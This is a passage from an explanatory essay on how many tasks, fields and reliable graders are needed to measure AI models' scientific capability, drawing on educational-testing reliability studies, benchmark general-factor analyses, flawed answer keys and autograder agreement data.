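*Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) reported on 186 fifth- and sixth-grade pupils who each did three hands-on science tasks. The pupils tested which of three paper towels absorbed the most water, used batteries, bulbs and wires to work out what was inside six mystery boxes, and designed experiments to find out whether sow bugs preferred damp or dry surroundings, and light or dark ones. Their scores depended on both their methods and their conclusions.

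The markers agreed well, but the pupils' results varied greatly between tasks. In an analysis of about 50 of the pupils, 82% of the variance came from the interaction between pupil and task, so different pupils did well on different tasks. The team found a weaker version of this pattern in a mathematics study, a California state science test and two studies of military jobs.

| Group | People in the analysis | Variance from person-task interaction | Tasks for a reliability of 0.80 |
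|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils, hands-on science | About 50 | 82% | 23 |
| Pupils, mathematics | 105 | 49% | 15 |
| Pupils, California science test | 120 | 48% | 8 |
| Navy machinist's mates | 26 | 60% | 17 |
| Marine Corps riflemen | 150 | 55% | 35 |

Reliability here is the share of the variance in people's average scores that reflects lasting differences between them. If V is the variance between people and E is the error variance on one task, the reliability of T tasks is V / (V + E/T). Some testing specialists regard 0.80 as the minimum for important decisions about individuals. In the hands-on science study, one task had a reliability of 0.15, so V was 15% of the total variance and E was 85%. At those values, reaching 0.80 takes about 23 tasks.

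Adding markers could not make up for having too few tasks. Brennan (2000), in *Performance Assessments From the Perspective of Generalizability Theory*, reanalysed the California results and calculated that five tasks with three markers each would have a reliability of 0.73. Ten tasks with one marker each would reach 0.82 with two-thirds as many markings. About 12 tasks would be needed to measure one pupil's level to within half a point, with 95% confidence, on the California test's scale of 0 to 4 for each task.

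Using longer tasks did not remove the need for many of them. Linn, Burton and colleagues (1995), in *Generalizability of New Standards Project 1993 Pilot Study Tasks in Mathematics*, studied mathematics tasks that took one to three hours each, including preparatory activities. They analysed six groups of tasks, with two markers for each answer. To reach a reliability of 0.80, a test would have needed 8 tasks in the most reliable group and more than 15 in the least reliable. These numbers are uncertain because each analysis had only 37 to 63 pupils, but in all six groups, variation between tasks caused more error than variation between markers.

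An evaluator cannot assume these numbers apply to language models. Reliability depends on how much the people in the study differ from one another, and 23 tasks might be far too many or too few for ranking a particular group of models. The studies show that task-sampling error can remain large even when the marking is good and the tasks are long and realistic. They also show that comparing people on the same tasks can still require many tasks. In the California data, the tasks differed mainly in which pupils found them hard and little in average difficulty, so little of the error would cancel when comparing two pupils.

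### Bad tasks or bad days

In 1997, Cronbach and three colleagues, including Brennan and Linn, objected to this interpretation of the school results. Most studies had tested pupils only once, so they could not show whether a pupil who did well with the sow bugs and badly with the paper towels was worse at problems like the paper towels one or would have done better on it another day.

The 1993 study provides some evidence on this question, because 26 of its pupils did the sow bug and paper towel tasks in both May and October. The interaction between pupil and task accounted for 32% of the variance in their scores, and the three-way interaction between pupil, task and occasion accounted for 59%. This means many pupils did better on one task in May and on the other in October. The percentages are imprecise because the study was so small and used only two tasks, but Shavelson and Ruiz-Primo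 (1998), in *On the Assessment of Science Achievement*, described it as perhaps the only one of its kind for practical science tests.

In *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments* (1999), Shavelson's group re-examined the data and agreed that both sources of error were substantial. Webb, Schlackman and Sugrue later gave eighth-grade pupils two electricity tests, each taken twice about a month apart. They too found that counting occasion as a source of error made science scores look less dependable.

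The objection weakens the case for one easy remedy, sorting tasks into groups of similar ones and sampling from each group, because sorting doesn't reduce the variance from a pupil's good and bad days. Adding tasks still works, because each new task also gives the pupil another chance to have a good or bad day, and the formula divides both kinds of variance by T. Repeating tasks becomes more valuable, however. If the estimates from the 26 pupils were accurate, testing each pupil ten times on every task would remove 58% of the combined error from these two sources.

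A language model can start every run with no memory of earlier ones, whereas a child tested repeatedly on the same task would learn from earlier attempts. Evaluators can therefore separate the two sources of error directly by running each task several times. They calculate the variance between runs of the same task, divide it by the number of runs per task, and subtract the result from the variance of the task averages. In the earlier example, with ten runs per task, the task averages would have a variance of 0.091. The variance between runs is 0.01, and subtracting a tenth of it, 0.001, leaves the true between-task variance of 0.09.

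This procedure measures only the random variation between runs in one set-up. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* points out that agreement between runs supports conclusions about that prompt and model alone. Evaluators who want to generalize further also have to vary the prompt. In Messing's MMLU results, the average score ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four versions of the prompt, but a long task with several rounds of follow-up questions could be more sensitive to such changes.

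### What the error bar means for a fixed benchmark

All these formulas treat the tasks as random draws from a larger population, which Miller calls hypothetical and unseen. Nobody draws expert-written tasks this way. The *FrontierScience* research tasks, for instance, are those left after several rounds of deliberate selection. A critic could reasonably object that the error bar describes random sampling that never took place.

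Whether task-sampling error matters depends on what the score is meant to measure. Messing notes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which concerns the wider set of questions they represent. For benchmark accuracy, an evaluator who runs every task has no task-sampling error. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) covers the case where the evaluator runs only M of the benchmark's N items. The between-item part of the squared error is multiplied by (1 − M/N), which reaches zero when M equals N.

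In the five-task example, the 50 runs measure the model's average on those five tasks to within about 3 points, and its average on similar tasks to within 37. The smaller margin applies only if the benchmark is treated as the whole universe of tasks. Brennan argues that for practical tests it is almost always better to generalize to similar tasks. Treating the tasks as fixed counts the interaction between person and task as part of the person's true score, which makes the test look more reliable without adding any information about other tasks.

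A small set of tasks is enough when the question is about those tasks themselves. For example, a security agency may want to know whether a model can write a workable protocol for one particular dangerous procedure. A single protocol that works in the laboratory would show that it can, and repeated attempts would show how often it succeeds.

A claim about scientific capability is much broader, so its error bar needs a more careful reading. The error bar estimates how much the score would change if similar specialists wrote another set of tasks under the same rules and selection process. OpenAI could check this estimate on the research questions it kept private. If GPT-5.2's pass rate on those were far outside the range of 14% to 36%, the 60 published questions would poorly represent even the pool they came from.

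## Whether skill in one field predicts skill in another

The formula for a single model's score gives sixty plant biology tasks the same error bar as sixty tasks from sixty different sciences. According to Premise 3, models do well or badly on whole fields often enough that the variety of tasks matters as well as the number.

### Sixty tasks, arranged four ways

Suppose that an evaluator picks F fields at random, writes n tasks for each and averages the results. The squared standard error of that average is:

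SE² = (between-field variance) / F + (within-field task variance) / (F × n)

The between-field variance measures how much the model's average score differs between fields, and the within-field task variance measures how much its scores differ between tasks in the same field. Adding tasks to existing fields reduces only the second term, while adding fields reduces both.

The table uses assumed variances of 0.02 between fields and 0.07 within fields. These sum to 0.09, the total variance in the earlier example, where the standard deviation was 0.30.

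| Arrangement of 60 tasks | Standard error of the overall score | Standard error of one field's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 field of 60 | 0.145 | 0.034 |
| 3 fields of 20 | 0.089 | 0.059 |
| 20 fields of 3 | 0.047 | 0.153 |
| 60 fields of 1 | 0.039 | 0.265 |

Spreading the same number of tasks over twenty fields instead of three almost halves the standard error. With three fields, the standard error would not fall below 0.082 however many tasks were added. Fourteen tasks, each from a different field, would give a slightly lower standard error of 0.080.

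With three tasks per field, the overall average is fairly precise, but the score for any one field is close to useless, as the last column shows. An evaluator who wants to publish a separate score for each field therefore needs more tasks in each. New fields also need new specialists. If opening a field costs as much as writing k tasks, the overall average is most precise for a given budget with about √(k × 0.07/0.02) tasks per field, which is about 2 when k is 1 and 6 when k is 10.

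Variety matters less when the claim covers only the three fields in the set, because the between-field term drops out and 60 tasks give a standard error of 0.034. It also matters less when the between-field variance is small. With a variance of 0.005, the standard error is 0.053 for three fields of 20 tasks and 0.038 for twenty fields of 3 tasks, and with zero variance the two are equal.

### The case for a general factor

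People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this in 1904 and explained it with a general factor, a single ability that contributes to performance on all the tests. If language models have a strong general factor too, an evaluator could measure it with a small set of tasks and infer a model's skill in fields those tasks don't cover.

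Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for a general factor in public test results from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They removed near-duplicates from a set of 3,862 models, which left 591. Scores on the 12 tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and knowledge were all positively correlated with one another. The average correlation was 0.73, compared with the usual 0.45 to 0.50 for human mental tests. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance in the models' scores, compared with 40 to 50% in people.

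Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, went further and put models and benchmarks on one scale. Their work, a collaboration between Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, gives each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. They fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. One number per model explained an average of 71% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. These figures measure how well the equation fits the scores used to fit it, which is easier than predicting scores on a benchmark nobody has run.

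The pattern also doesn't seem to depend much on subject. Epoch AI sorted benchmarks into four categories (mathematics, coding, reasoning and other) and compared how the same models ranked on different benchmarks. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories.

Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) provide the most practical support for a small set in *tinyBenchmarks*. They aimed to estimate a model's score on MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, from only 100 of them. Their preferred method uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing, to estimate each question's difficulty and the abilities it calls for, based on which models answered it correctly. The method then groups similar questions, picks one from each group and weights it by the size of the group. A final adjustment uses the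 same statistical model to predict the language model's answers to the remaining questions.

The team built the method with results from three-quarters of 395 models and tested it on the rest. Even when the test models were the most recent ones, the average error was under 2 percentage points. Errors were only slightly larger for 40 models that developers had specialised for areas such as code, biology or finance.

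For a model that scores 65%, a random sample of 100 questions would have an average error of about 4 points, and reducing it to 2 would take roughly 360 questions. Good selection therefore made each question as informative as three or four random ones. If the same were true of expert-written science tasks, 60 well-chosen tasks might measure a model as precisely as 200 random ones.

### Choosing 100 questions from 14,000

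Maia Polo and colleagues cut the cost of running a benchmark by a factor of 140. But before their program could identify representative questions, people had to write all 14,000 questions and hundreds of models had to answer them. The AI Security Institute had a different problem in 2024, because it had only a handful of tasks to choose from.

The 100 selected questions represent the full set of MMLU questions, which covers 57 subjects, so their success supports using a small number of tasks from a varied collection, but not a small number of fields. Maia Polo and colleagues also expect larger errors if new models break the old patterns, for instance by failing simple questions while answering hard ones, and they recommend regularly updating the selection with results from newer models. For tasks that take a specialist hours to write and need a rubric to mark, these updates would mean repeatedly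 running dozens of models on the full set.

### Correlations among the best models

The correlation between two tests depends on how much the models differ in ability. Almost any test will rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one, so a data set that spans those years will show high correlations between almost any two tests. Epoch AI warns that this affects its own figures. An evaluator choosing between the best current models is comparing a much narrower range of ability.

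A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Let r be the correlation between two tests in a broad group of models, and suppose that an evaluator looks only at a subgroup whose scores on the first test have u times the original standard deviation. If the relationship between the tests is otherwise unchanged, the correlation in the subgroup is:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If the spread among models shrinks to a quarter of the original, Ilić and Gignac's average correlation of 0.73 falls to 0.26. A quarter is plausible, because on the scale that Ho and colleagues built, the top ten models were within about 0.2 units of one another, while Claude 2.0 and GPT-5 were 1.25 units apart. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found similarly close scores at the top of a leaderboard based on human votes, where the best models from four companies were within 25 rating points of one another in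 March 2026. If those ratings work like chess ratings, a model with a 25-point lead would win about 54% of comparisons.

There is little direct evidence on recent models. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. For the 19 with complete results on five benchmarks, a single component accounted for 90% of the variance. This was partly because later models were better at everything, and the share fell to 77% after Krakauer removed the time trend. Krakauer also repeated the analysis on four of the benchmarks with the models grouped by release date. The share was 92% for models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for the next six months and 64% for models released after that.

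The decline fits the idea that reasoning models have begun to specialise, but the last group contains only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm the change statistically. Four models can produce at most three components, so the first would explain at least a third of the variance, and usually much more, even if the scores were unrelated. The benchmarks were also old, and the best models had little room left to differ on some of them. The 77% figure is better evidence because it is based on 19 models. It indicates a strong general factor, though a weaker one than the raw scores suggest.

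The tests in these studies also have little in common with long scientific tasks. Nine of the 12 tests in Ilić and Gignac's study came from MMLU, and the median model had about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which was small even in 2024. Ilić and Gignac think the similarity of the tests may have inflated their general factor. Epoch AI's data are more varied and include programming and computer-use tasks, but none of the four categories is a science, so they can't be used to compare performance across sciences.

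### One ability or many investments

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible explanations for why models improve at everything together. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds.

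If one deep ability underlies a model's skill across fields, that skill would carry over to an untested field such as polymer chemistry, even if no developer had thought about polymers. If skill instead depends on which fields developers have worked on, a model could lag in polymer chemistry for years while its scores on popular benchmarks rose, and a general factor calculated from those benchmarks would not reveal the lag.

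The main component in Epoch AI's analysis explained about half of the variance. Epoch AI found some evidence for the contingent world in the next component, though it was only borderline significant. This component separated models that were good at agentic tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite profile.

OpenAI's models had the five lowest scores on this second component, and versions of Anthropic's Claude had the five highest. Ho and colleagues saw the same split in individual benchmarks, with Claude models scoring higher than predicted on a programming test and lower than predicted on one that uses images.

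Training a model for one field could widen the gaps between its abilities in different fields. Epoch AI notes that a highly specialised model may score low on its general index while being very capable in its own domain. A single score could therefore be misleading for a specialised science model such as GPT-Rosalind. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) refits the index with four abilities instead of one, including scientific knowledge and reasoning. Models have surpassed every human group on that axis, though according to the paper this arguably reflects breadth of recall more than the ability to do science.

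### A predicted ranking is not a predicted level

Suppose that three models score 90%, 80% and 70% in chemistry and 40%, 30% and 20% in biology. The scores in the two fields are perfectly correlated, but using a model's chemistry score as an estimate of its biology score would give a number 50 points too high. An analysis of the general factor would not show this gap, because it rescales each test's scores before comparing them.

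The equation that Ho and colleagues use gives each benchmark its own difficulty, but evaluators can estimate that difficulty only by running models on the benchmark. An evaluator who wants to know how well a model does in a field with no tasks therefore has to commission some.

A strong general factor is much more useful for comparing models than for estimating their absolute success rates. If two models' scores have a correlation of 0.9 both across fields and across tasks within each field, the standard error of the difference between them is 4.0 percentage points with three fields of 20 tasks and 2.1 points with twenty fields of 3. Three fields might then be enough to show that one model is ten points better than another. Similarly, the AI Security Institute's three biology tasks could give a fair idea of which models are improving at planning experiments in general, but they wouldn't show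 how many chemistry protocols would work.

### Forty-three research scenarios

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the most detailed evidence on how models' skill varies within science. Its benchmark, Scientific Discovery Evaluation (SDE), has 1,125 questions in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics. Specialists in each field broke real research projects down into 43 scenarios, such as predicting the product of a reaction or finding the gene behind a trait. Each scenario has at least five questions, either multiple-choice or short-answer, and a panel reviewed every question. Some questions came from existing data sets, including GPQA.

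GPT-5 scored 86% on GPQA Diamond but 60 to 75% in the four SDE fields. The margins in the table are approximate and exclude uncertainty from the choice of scenarios in each field.

| Field | Questions | GPT-5's score | Approximate 95% margin | Best score and model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 200 | 69% | 6 points | 71%, Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Chemistry | 276 | 60% | 8 points | 60%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
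| Materials science | 486 | 75% | 5 points | 75%, GPT-5 |
| Physics | 163 | 60% | 8 points | 60%, GPT-5 |

The 15-point gap between materials science and physics is larger than its margin of error of about 10 points, so it is unlikely to be due to which questions the specialists happened to write for those scenarios. It is less certain that GPT-5 is better at materials science than physics in general. Treating the scenarios as a sample of each field raises the margin to about 19 points, assuming that scenario scores within a field have a standard deviation of 20 points. Differences in which model leads each field mean little, because Claude Opus 4.1 led GPT-5 by two points in biology and the top two models in chemistry had the same rounded score.

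GPT-5's four scores have a variance of about 0.005, well below the 0.02 in the earlier example. Its scores on individual scenarios vary much more. In chemistry alone, GPT-5 scored 85% on retrosynthesis (working backwards from a molecule to the ingredients for making it) and 23% on identifying molecules from nuclear magnetic resonance spectra. The gap is 62 points, with a margin of error of about 18. Part of it may come from the format, because the retrosynthesis questions were multiple-choice and the spectrum questions required the model to write out a structure. If the 43 scenario scores roughly follow a bell curve, a range of at least 62 points suggests a variance of about 0.02 or more, although some of that is noise from scenarios with few questions.

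"Field" may therefore be the wrong category to spread tasks across. A set with 20 retrosynthesis tasks would count as covering chemistry but would badly overstate GPT-5's ability in it. The same formula applies if F counts kinds of work instead of sciences. On this evidence, an evaluator would gain more from varying the work within chemistry than from adding a fifth science with similar questions.

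The models mostly struggled with the same scenarios. In chemistry and physics, scores for every pair of the four leading models correlated above 0.8 across scenarios. A general factor can therefore coexist with large differences between kinds of work. As in the example of the three models, the order of the models stays fairly stable while their scores rise and fall together.

### Eight projects and no overall winner

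Song and colleagues also tested models on eight research projects, including protein design, gene editing and the search for equations that describe a physical system. In each project, a model proposed candidates, a computer program scored them, and the model used the best ones to make new proposals. No model led on all eight projects in the main comparison, which covered GPT-5, a version of GPT-5 for ordinary chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1.

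That result is weaker evidence of specialisation than it sounds. A model with an 80% chance of winning each project would win all eight only 17% of the time, and if four models were closely matched, it would be very unlikely for any of them to win all eight. The projects also used only one search strategy and one prompting method, so a different set-up might have changed some of the winners.

In the more informative retrosynthesis project, GPT-4o, an older model that does not reason at length before answering, produced the best results. It beat GPT-5 even though GPT-5 averaged 66% across all the SDE scenarios and GPT-4o 49%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research*. Song and colleagues found that much of the problem arose because GPT-5 and other models wrote invalid molecules more often when they had to plan a whole route. GPT-5's score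 of 85% on retrosynthesis questions did not predict this difficulty.

In other projects, models did better than their answers to short questions suggested. No model was good at questions about the properties of transition metal complexes, which are molecules built around a metal atom, yet three of the four found the best candidate among 1.37 million in fewer than 100 proposals. Skill at short questions can be a poor guide to skill at a longer task, even within one narrow speciality. This is a problem for any attempt to infer skill at longer tasks from a general factor built on short questions.

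### Large gaps that are hard to interpret

Rubric-marked tasks can produce even larger differences between fields. ByteDance Seed's *Xpertbench* (2026) has 1,346 tasks from finance, law, education, healthcare, engineering, computing and the humanities, most with 15 to 40 marking criteria. GPT-5.4 scored 84.65% in finance and 42.84% in engineering and applied sciences. If it attempted all 244 finance tasks and all 275 in engineering and applied sciences, the margin of error on the 42-point gap is at most about 7 points. Even with only 40 tasks in each field, it would be at most about 19 points.

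Chance cannot explain a gap of that size, but differences in task difficulty might. The specialists who wrote the tasks aimed for problems that leading models would often fail, and the engineers may have succeeded more often than the finance specialists. A human baseline in each field would help show whether a model is weak in that field or the tasks are harder. Comparing models also helps, because a harder set of tasks lowers every model's score. *Xpertbench* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 did especially well in law and the humanities while GPT-5.4 dominated finance, and differences in difficulty alone would not produce that pattern.

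*FrontierScience* found broadly similar results across subjects, but it has only 20 research tasks per science. The difference between two pass rates near 25% therefore has a margin of error of about 27 points, so a model could be considerably worse at biology than at physics without the results showing it.

Measuring the between-field variance before deciding how widely to spread the tasks takes a lot of data. In the example with twenty fields of 3 tasks each, the estimate of 0.02 would have a standard error of about 0.015, so 60 tasks would be too few to distinguish it reliably from zero. An evaluator making a claim about science as a whole can decide without a precise estimate, because spreading a fixed number of tasks more widely does not make the overall score less precise, even if the variance is zero. It does require extra recruitment and make the score for each field less precise.

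## How grading errors affect larger task sets

Spreading tasks over twenty fields means writing and testing rubrics in each one, and Premise 4 is that grading can stay sound as this happens. Three separate faults could prevent that. A rubric or answer key may be wrong or incomplete, so even a flawless grader would give the wrong score. The autograder may misapply a sound rubric. The threshold that turns points into a pass may have no scientific meaning.

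To see how far extra tasks can help, let b be the average grading error across all the tasks an evaluator might have written, and let the error on individual tasks vary around that average. Leaving aside variation between runs, the expected squared error of a score based on T tasks is:

b² + (between-task variance + variance of the grading errors) / T

If half the rubrics add 10 points to a score and the other half subtract 10, b is zero and the errors cancel as T grows. If every rubric adds 10 points, a thousand tasks will give a very precise score that is 10 points too high.

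### Wrong answer keys

If a share e of a benchmark's answer keys is wrong, a perfect model loses the point on each of those questions, so it scores at most about 1 − e. With 10% of the keys wrong, its maximum score is about 90% whether the benchmark has 20 questions or 2,000. A weaker model that answers a share p of the questions correctly scores about p(1 − e), plus any points it gains by making the same mistakes as the person who wrote the key.

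The best-documented case is *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that builds AI systems for science, later used human reviewers and AI tools to audit the biology and chemistry questions. It concluded that about 29% of the answers were incorrect or misleading according to published research (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). On that estimate, a model that answered every question correctly would score only about 71% in these subjects. FutureHouse also released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

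Phan and colleagues replied with lower figures. They estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers across the whole benchmark and about 18% in biology, chemistry and health, or 25% when one reviewer's verdict was enough. The original reviewers did not have to check a full solution if this would take more than five minutes. The team also announced HLE-Rolling, a version of the benchmark that it can keep correcting. Even at the lowest of these estimates, the ceiling is well below 100%, and the spread between them shows how hard it is to measure e when specialists disagree.

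Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) made a much larger correction in *HLE-Verified*. Outside specialists and several AI models checked every question, and experts at Alibaba made the final decisions. They approved 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and classified 689 as uncertain. One chemistry question, for example, gave molecular masses that could not add up to the stated total.

Some of the 1,143 repairs changed only the written explanation, which does not affect scores. The seven models in the main results gained 30 to 40 percentage points on questions where the problem or answer changed, and 8 to 12 points across all the text-only questions. The ratio of these gains suggests that about a quarter of the text-only questions had a repair that could affect the score. The gains may be slightly too large because AI models helped find the errors and propose repairs, which could have biased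 the new answers towards those that models tend to give.

The repairs had less effect on the ranking. They broke one tie and otherwise left the seven models in the same order, though GPT-5.2's gap behind Gemini 3 Pro shrank from 7 points to 5. On the repaired questions alone, GPT-5.2 rose from third place to first. The gains were largest in physics and in biology and medicine, so the faulty answer keys had also distorted comparisons between fields.

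Filtering for difficulty increases the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Phan and colleagues tested each question on leading models and rejected those that the models answered correctly. A question with a wrong key usually passes this filter, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. Suppose that 5 of 100 draft questions have wrong keys and a model solves 60 of the other 95. Discarding those 60 leaves 40 questions, of which 5, or 12.5%, have wrong keys. Any benchmark that selects questions that models fail, including *FrontierScience*, therefore needs more careful checking than an unfiltered one.

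### Valid methods that a rubric leaves out

An accurate rubric can still omit a valid method. The autograder used by Pencharz and colleagues cannot check facts, so it has no independent way to distinguish a valid but unlisted method from an invented one. Long-form tasks are graded on a cumulative scale, so an answer that substitutes one such method can lose most of its points.

In *Rubricon* (2026), which describes an automated method for improving rubrics, a language model compared answers with an expert's reference answer and turned any differences into new criteria. These criteria tended to require the expert's particular choices, which risked penalising other correct answers. Rubrics written by people have the same problem to a lesser degree. In *RubricBench* (2026), 8.4% of 574 human-written criteria were highly rigid but of little importance, compared with 13.7% of 732 model-written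 criteria.

Rubrics can also miss faults in an answer. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark on open research problems, compared its rubrics with the criticisms experts made when reviewing the submissions. The rubrics covered 97% of the major weaknesses the experts identified. For comments on scientific quality and impact, coverage fell to 89% when averaged over papers and 75% when all the comments were pooled. The pooled figure is lower because the rubrics covered a smaller share of the comments on papers that received more of them.

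Rubrics that omit valid methods lower scores and rubrics that omit possible faults raise them, but the two effects are not necessarily equal. The balance may also shift as models improve, because a model that finds good methods its examiners did not think of will lose more points to incomplete rubrics than a model that copies standard protocols.

### The AI Security Institute's expert check

In the petunia task, experts marked down more than 70% of the answers they checked. The Institute designed this check to catch generous grading. For each task, it randomly picks five answers that the autograder rated feasible and asks two experts to grade them. If the petunia sample had the usual five answers, the experts marked down at least four, and the 95% Wilson interval for four out of five is 38% to 96%.

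Most of the disagreement that Pencharz and colleagues describe concerned the vector, the piece of DNA that carries the new gene into the chloroplast. The rubric required answers to name a specific vector. Many proposed a generic chloroplast vector, which the autograder often accepted. The experts, who followed the rubric closely instead of using their own discretion, rejected it.

The autograder clearly misapplied the rubric here, but the rubric itself may have been wrong. Pencharz and colleagues ask whether naming the vector makes the procedure much more likely to work. If so, the rubric should state explicitly that a generic vector fails. Otherwise, the requirement should be removed, and the autograder's original scores were more accurate than the experts'.

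Either repair is specific to chloroplast engineering, so it would not help with the Institute's task on producing large quantities of an antifungal bacterium. There, the autograder may be too lenient about the growth medium or the temperature, and only a specialist in that procedure can say which details matter. Pencharz and colleagues found such problems hard to predict, because they tend to appear when new models write more detailed answers. A rubric that worked for last year's models may therefore need another repair this year.

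Writing vaguer rubrics would probably make grading less accurate, even though repairs to them would be easier to reuse across tasks. *SoK* (2026), a review of automatic grading for legal answers, concludes that using a rubric written for the specific task improves an autograder's agreement with human graders more than anything else.

The 70% figure cannot be used to correct the published score, because an answer marked down from 8 to 6 still counts as feasible. If every downgraded answer had fallen below 5, o1-preview's score would drop from 86% to about 26%, and if none had, it would not change. The experts also could not find good answers that the autograder had failed, because they regraded only answers it had passed.

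### How closely autograders agree with experts

Later studies give more precise figures. Most report Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. In *BIABench* (2026), AI agents analysed microscope images, and a cell biologist regraded 20 of their runs without seeing the autograder's decisions. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared autograders with five experts. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested an autograder on university students' written answers to chemistry exams.

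The largest of these tests covers research reports and programming. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models to decide whether an answer met a single criterion, using 2,458 answer-criterion pairs. They report balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on met criteria and accuracy on unmet criteria.

| Study | Work graded | Autograder against human labels | Human comparison |
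|---|---|---|---|
| *BIABench* | Image analysis by AI agents | 87% agreement, kappa 0.67 | None (one expert) |
| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* | Scientific laws proposed by models | Kappa 0.77 to 0.84 | Kappa 0.62 to 0.91 |
| Rao and Callison-Burch | Students' chemistry answers | 78.0% agreement, or 80.7% with five graded examples | None |
| Peng and colleagues | Research reports | 94.7% balanced accuracy (best model) | 94.5% |
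| Peng and colleagues | Programming sessions | 89.4% balanced accuracy (best model) | 90.5% |

The best autograders now apply a clear criterion about as reliably as a trained human. However, Peng and colleagues first removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify, so their figures do not cover the worst rubrics. Rao and Callison-Burch used one of Google's cheaper models, which partly explains their lower figures.

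Graders can agree closely on single criteria but poorly on whole answers. In *BIABench*, whole-run scores based on the expert's decisions had a correlation of only 0.54 with those based on the autograder's. With 20 runs, the 95% interval is wide, from roughly 0.13 to 0.79. The expert's own rubric scores had almost no correlation (−0.03) with the accuracy of the agents' results. This shows that an agent can get good marks for method and still produce wrong results, but it doesn't prove that the marking was bad, because the rubric assesses how an agent carried out and reported its analysis. *BIABench* ranks agents only by the accuracy of their results.

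The autograder was also more lenient than the expert. It passed 27% of the items that the expert had failed, and failed 7% of those the expert had passed. These errors raised the overall pass rate by only two points because the agents met most of the criteria, but they would raise the scores of weaker work much more. With the same error rates, an answer that met 25% of the criteria would score 44%, and one that met 95% would score 90%, so a true gap of 70 points would appear as 46. Any gap would shrink to 66% of its true size, and an evaluator would need roughly 2.3 times as many tasks to detect it.

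An agreement rate alone does not show which grading errors will cancel out across tasks. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the AI Security Institute, distinguishes them using a statistical model that predicts each score from the grader, the language model that wrote the answer, the task and features such as length. It estimates a consistent difference between the autograder and human graders as a grader effect, which adding tasks will not remove. It estimates differences that occur only on particular tasks as interactions between grader and task, which can average out.

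In one of the paper's examples, agreement between graders is worse than chance by the standard measure. Agreement rises sharply once the model subtracts each grader's usual harshness or leniency, so most of the disagreement came from consistent bias. All the examples use simulated data, so they show that the method can separate bias from noise but don't estimate how biased real autograders are.

The same model can test whether an autograder favours answers from its own family of models. That bias is especially harmful because it does not cancel when an evaluator compares two models on the same tasks. When Rao and Callison-Burch graded research reports on 65 questions, the results depended on the autograder. OpenAI's system scored 62% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader and 77% with Gemini 3 Flash. Google's system came first both times, but its lead was statistically significant only with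 Claude as the grader.

Running the autograder again does little to correct shared mistakes. Peng and colleagues found that majority voting improved reliability but that each added vote helped less, as one would expect if some errors recur on every vote. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* that changing only the prompt or only the model also leaves some biases in place. For example, a model can still prefer its own writing when given a new prompt, and the order of the rubric's items can still bias the grades after a change of model.

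Shared biases in grading can be small. *LabCompiler* (2026), which tests how well models turn written laboratory protocols into steps that people and machines can carry out, had pairs of experts regrade answers without seeing the autograder's scores. Across the audited tasks, the average expert and autograder scores differed by less than two points. Premise 4 can therefore hold, at least for the average score, but each new kind of task needs its own evidence.

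### What a pass threshold does to the scores

Even with perfect marking, the choice of pass mark can change which model ranks higher. Suppose model A scores 6 out of 10 on every task, while model B scores 8 on half of them and 2 on the rest. A has the higher average (6 versus 5). With a pass mark of 7, as in *FrontierScience*, A passes nothing and B passes half. With a pass mark of 5, as in a long-form task, A passes everything and B still passes half. Adding tasks would make these figures more precise, but it would not settle which one to use.

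A model's average share of points can be much higher than its pass rate. On *LifeSciBench*, OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind earned an average of 57.6% of the points and passed 36.1% of the tasks. A passing threshold is easier to defend when it corresponds to something outside the rubric, such as whether a procedure works. The Institute's laboratory tests partly support its feasibility level in this way.

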